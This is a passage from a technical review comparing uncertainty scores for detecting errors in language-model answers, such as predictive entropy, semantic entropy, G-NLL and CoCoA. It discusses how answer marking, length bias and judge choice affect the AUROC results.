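| Predictive entropy | 0.779 | 0.690 | 0.562 | 0.677 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.799 | 0.705 | 0.563 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.795 | 0.701 | 0.574 | 0.690 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | 0.826 | 0.719 | 0.617 | 0.721 |

G-NLL was best in 13 of the 18 settings, and its lead was statistically significant in five of those. It lost to at least one sampling method in all three settings for the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which is the closest of the six to a modern chat model. The other two losses were on sentences generated by Falcon Mamba.

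No score worked well on sentences. Predictive entropy ranged from 0.55 to 0.59, barely better than chance. G-NLL was somewhat better, but it also includes the surprisal of the wording. Dividing G-NLL by length reduced its average on sentences from 0.617 to 0.547.

The practical differences are smaller than the AUROCs suggest. If a system declines to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, the average accuracy on the rest is 72.9% with G-NLL, 72.0% with length-normalised predictive entropy and 71.2% with predictive entropy. The stronger argument for G-NLL is that it takes less computation, since it uses only the answer that the user sees.

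The choice of which single answer to score affects error detection. On TriviaQA, the surprisal of a greedy answer detected errors much better than that of a randomly sampled one, and beam search was slightly better still. But when Aichberger and colleagues used a five-candidate beam search for both the score and the marked answer on all the tasks, the average AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.709. On sentences it fell from 0.617 to 0.572. Searching more thoroughly for probable answers therefore does not reliably improve error detection.

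The choice of marker affected AUROC more than the choice of score did. For the same short answers, switching from word overlap to the model judge lowered every AUROC in the table by about 0.1 and reduced G-NLL's lead over count-based semantic entropy from 0.019 to 0.010.

### How marking errors reorder the scores

Random marking errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves this with a formula that simplifies to

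measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share marked wrong that really are wrong. The factor a + b − 1 is the same for every uncertainty score, so random marking errors shrink the differences between scores without changing their order, apart from chance variation.

The shrinkage can be severe for an accurate model. Suppose the marker makes random mistakes on 5% of answers and the true AUROC is 0.80. If the model is right half the time, the measured value is 0.77. If the model is right 95% of the time, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured value is 0.65. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simpler formula that depends only on the marker's error rate, which is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common.

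Marking errors that correlate with an uncertainty score can change how the scores rank. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of short right, short wrong, long right and long wrong answers. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marker rejects every long answer but marks the short ones correctly, two thirds of the answers marked wrong are long, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.83. Any score that rises with length, including predictive entropy and G-NLL, can benefit in the same way.

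*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of marking answers. It used four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The models answered in one brief sentence, generated with greedy decoding. The human evaluation mentioned earlier covered only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, each marked by four people.

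The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the marking method. Answer length alone was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or by comparing sentence encodings, but it ranked last when language models marked them. The study suggests that the same bias inflated the ranking of single-answer probability in the earlier tests by Fadeeva and colleagues. The study's "naive entropy" applies the probability weights twice, an error described earlier, so its results for that score don't apply to the standard estimate.

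Part of the problem was the overlap score threshold above which an answer counts as correct. The best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were, and a badly chosen one labelled nearly all answers the same way. One version of ROUGE-L avoids the length bias by measuring only how much of the reference appears in the answer, but a model can exploit it by listing several possible answers, one of which is correct.

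The study recommends using a language model as the judge and checking its marks against human ones before using it on a new task. It also warns against using the same model to judge answers and calculate the uncertainty score, since the marks and scores could share errors. Features other than length could also cause bias. Rare words, for example, could raise an answer's surprisal and reduce its overlap with the reference.

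### Making the test harder to game

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how much a researcher could make a method look better by choosing how to mark the answers. The first column gives top-three shares, as in the earlier table, averaged over several model judges. The second column gives the shares under whichever marking most favoured the score in that row.

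| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0% | 13% |
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Surprisal of the least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

With favourable marking, G-NLL overtakes length-normalised semantic entropy, and answer length looks better than most of the serious methods. Predictive entropy is not competitive even with the most favourable marking.

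One remedy is to use several judges that differ in model and prompt, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which is larger than most of the differences between scores in the table of Aichberger and colleagues' results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement.

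Some tasks can be graded without a judge, because a program can run tests on code or check whether a text meets explicit constraints, such as a required word count. The paper used one dataset of each kind. Individual judges did poorly on the constrained texts unless the researchers adapted the prompt, because a valid text can have a completely different meaning from the reference.

The paper also proposes two tests that don't depend on whether an answer is correct. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no known answer or that the supplied passage can't answer. The other is the word-shuffling test mentioned earlier. Marking is less likely to bias these tests, but they don't measure error detection directly. A score could separate scrambled passages from intact ones perfectly and still fail to flag an answer that repeats a common misconception.

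The paper summarises results across tasks using Elo ratings, which come from chess. It treats each combination of model and dataset as a game between two uncertainty scores, and the score with the better result wins. A score rated 400 points above another is about ten times as likely to win as to lose. Elo ratings can compare scores tested on only partly overlapping tasks. However, they count only wins, so an AUROC advantage of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.1.

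No score was best on every task. G-NLL and EigenScore, a measure based on the model's internal activations, both did well on longer outputs in code generation. All the scores did poorly on base models, so the paper recommends evaluating base models separately from instruction-tuned ones.

Even when uncertainty scores rank answers well, a user can't tell from a score of 2.4 nats how likely an answer is to be right. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, convert scores into confidences by sorting marked examples into bins by uncertainty and averaging the quality in each bin. If 70% of the answers with scores between 2 and 3 nats were right, a new answer with a score of 2.4 gets a confidence of 0.7. This requires marked examples that resemble the questions users will ask, and it depends on the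 same marking as the AUROC.

### Length as a baseline

Length can also be a genuine sign of error. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which several copies of a language model read one another's answers and revise their own. They tested two such systems, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, on about 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The responses contain explanations and vary greatly in length. A program marked them by comparing the extracted final answer with the reference or by running tests on the code, so length should have had little direct effect on the marks.

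Two checks were used to separate uncertainty from response length. The first sorts the questions into four bands by response length, computes the AUROC within each band, and averages the results. The second predicts correctness from length alone and measures how much the AUROC rises when the uncertainty score is added. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model, system and benchmark.

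| Score for the final response | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC within length bands | Gain when added to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | – |
| Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 |
| Surprisal of one response | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 |
| Surprisal per token of one response | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 |

Token count detected errors better than any of the three probability scores. This advantage mostly disappeared within length bands, because responses in the same band have similar lengths. The performance of predictive entropy hardly changed within the bands, which suggests that very little of its signal came from length. Adding predictive entropy to length also improved detection more than adding the surprisal of a single response did. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 20 combinations for predictive entropy and in five for surprisal.

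This is some evidence that sampling provides information about errors that a single response doesn't. But Li and colleagues don't define their predictive entropy clearly, and 200 questions per benchmark is a small sample. At the least, the results support including length as a baseline in any test where responses vary in length. A score that doesn't outperform a token count may still be useful, but only if it adds information to that count.

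A larger gain in the same paper came from averaging surprisal over all the messages the copies wrote, instead of using only the final response. This raised the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.709. Within length bands, the AUROC of the averaged surprisal was still 0.669.

### Combining probability with agreement

A single answer's surprisal doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about the facts or only about which of several equivalent wordings to use. Aichberger and colleagues derive a version of their score that uses the most probable meaning instead of the most probable string. This version would again require several samples, and they leave testing it to future work.

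Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, use samples to check one particular answer. They argue that an average over samples describes the whole distribution and may not suit the output that the user receives. Their method multiplies the uncertainty u of the chosen answer y* by its average disagreement with M sampled answers:

CoCoA = u(y*) × (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − g(y*, yᵢ)]

The similarity g is between 0 and 1. If g were 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the second factor would be the share of samples that differ in meaning from the chosen answer.

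For example, suppose a correct sentence has a surprisal of 3 nats because the model could have worded it in many ways, but its average similarity to the samples is 0.95. Its score is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. A wrong one-word answer with a surprisal of 0.7 nats that disagrees with half of the samples scores 0.35. Surprisal alone would rank the correct sentence as more uncertain than the wrong answer. The product can miss an error that every sample repeats, because the second factor is then close to zero and the score is low even if the token probabilities indicate some uncertainty.

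Vashurin and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset. They chose the most probable of the sampled answers. The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over the models. Perplexity is e raised to the length-normalised surprisal (the surprisal per token), so on its own it ranks answers in the same order as that surprisal.

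| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 42% | 40% | 16% |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 46% | 45% | 18% |
| Semantic entropy | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| Surprisal of the chosen answer | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Surprisal × disagreement | 51% | 65% | 35% |
| Perplexity of the chosen answer | 58% | 61% | 37% |
| Perplexity × disagreement | 61% | 67% | 38% |

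Multiplying by disagreement improved surprisal in all nine combinations of model and task, and perplexity in eight. The gain was largest for surprisal on translation, where a sentence usually has many good wordings.

The results only partly support the argument against averaging. Predictive entropy did better than the chosen answer's surprisal in six of the nine combinations, which conflicts with Aichberger and colleagues' results. With length normalisation, the chosen answer's surprisal did better in all nine. Length normalisation greatly improved that measure here, whereas it harmed G-NLL.

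Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Aichberger and colleagues used greedy answers to questions and marked them right or wrong. The CoCoA tests used only base models, chose the answer from a set of samples, and included translations and summaries. Choosing the most probable sample also favours short answers, which could change how surprisal relates to quality. Neither set of results shows that one single-answer score is best in general.

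The LM-Polygraph benchmark is broader, covering about 30 uncertainty methods and eleven tasks, including fact-checking in four languages. It classes predictive entropy as requiring a lot of computation and the probability of a single answer as requiring little, and reports that simple probability scores often perform about as well as more demanding methods. These scores can also be used on one claim within a long text, which is difficult with whole sampled texts.

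CoCoA still requires most of the computation that sampling does. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as potentially too computationally demanding when a system has to respond quickly, but as a strong upper limit on what methods of this kind can achieve. Calling it an upper limit seems too generous, because in Li and colleagues' tests on multi-agent systems, the better of two versions of CoCoA had an average AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.621 for surprisal alone and 0.663 for length.
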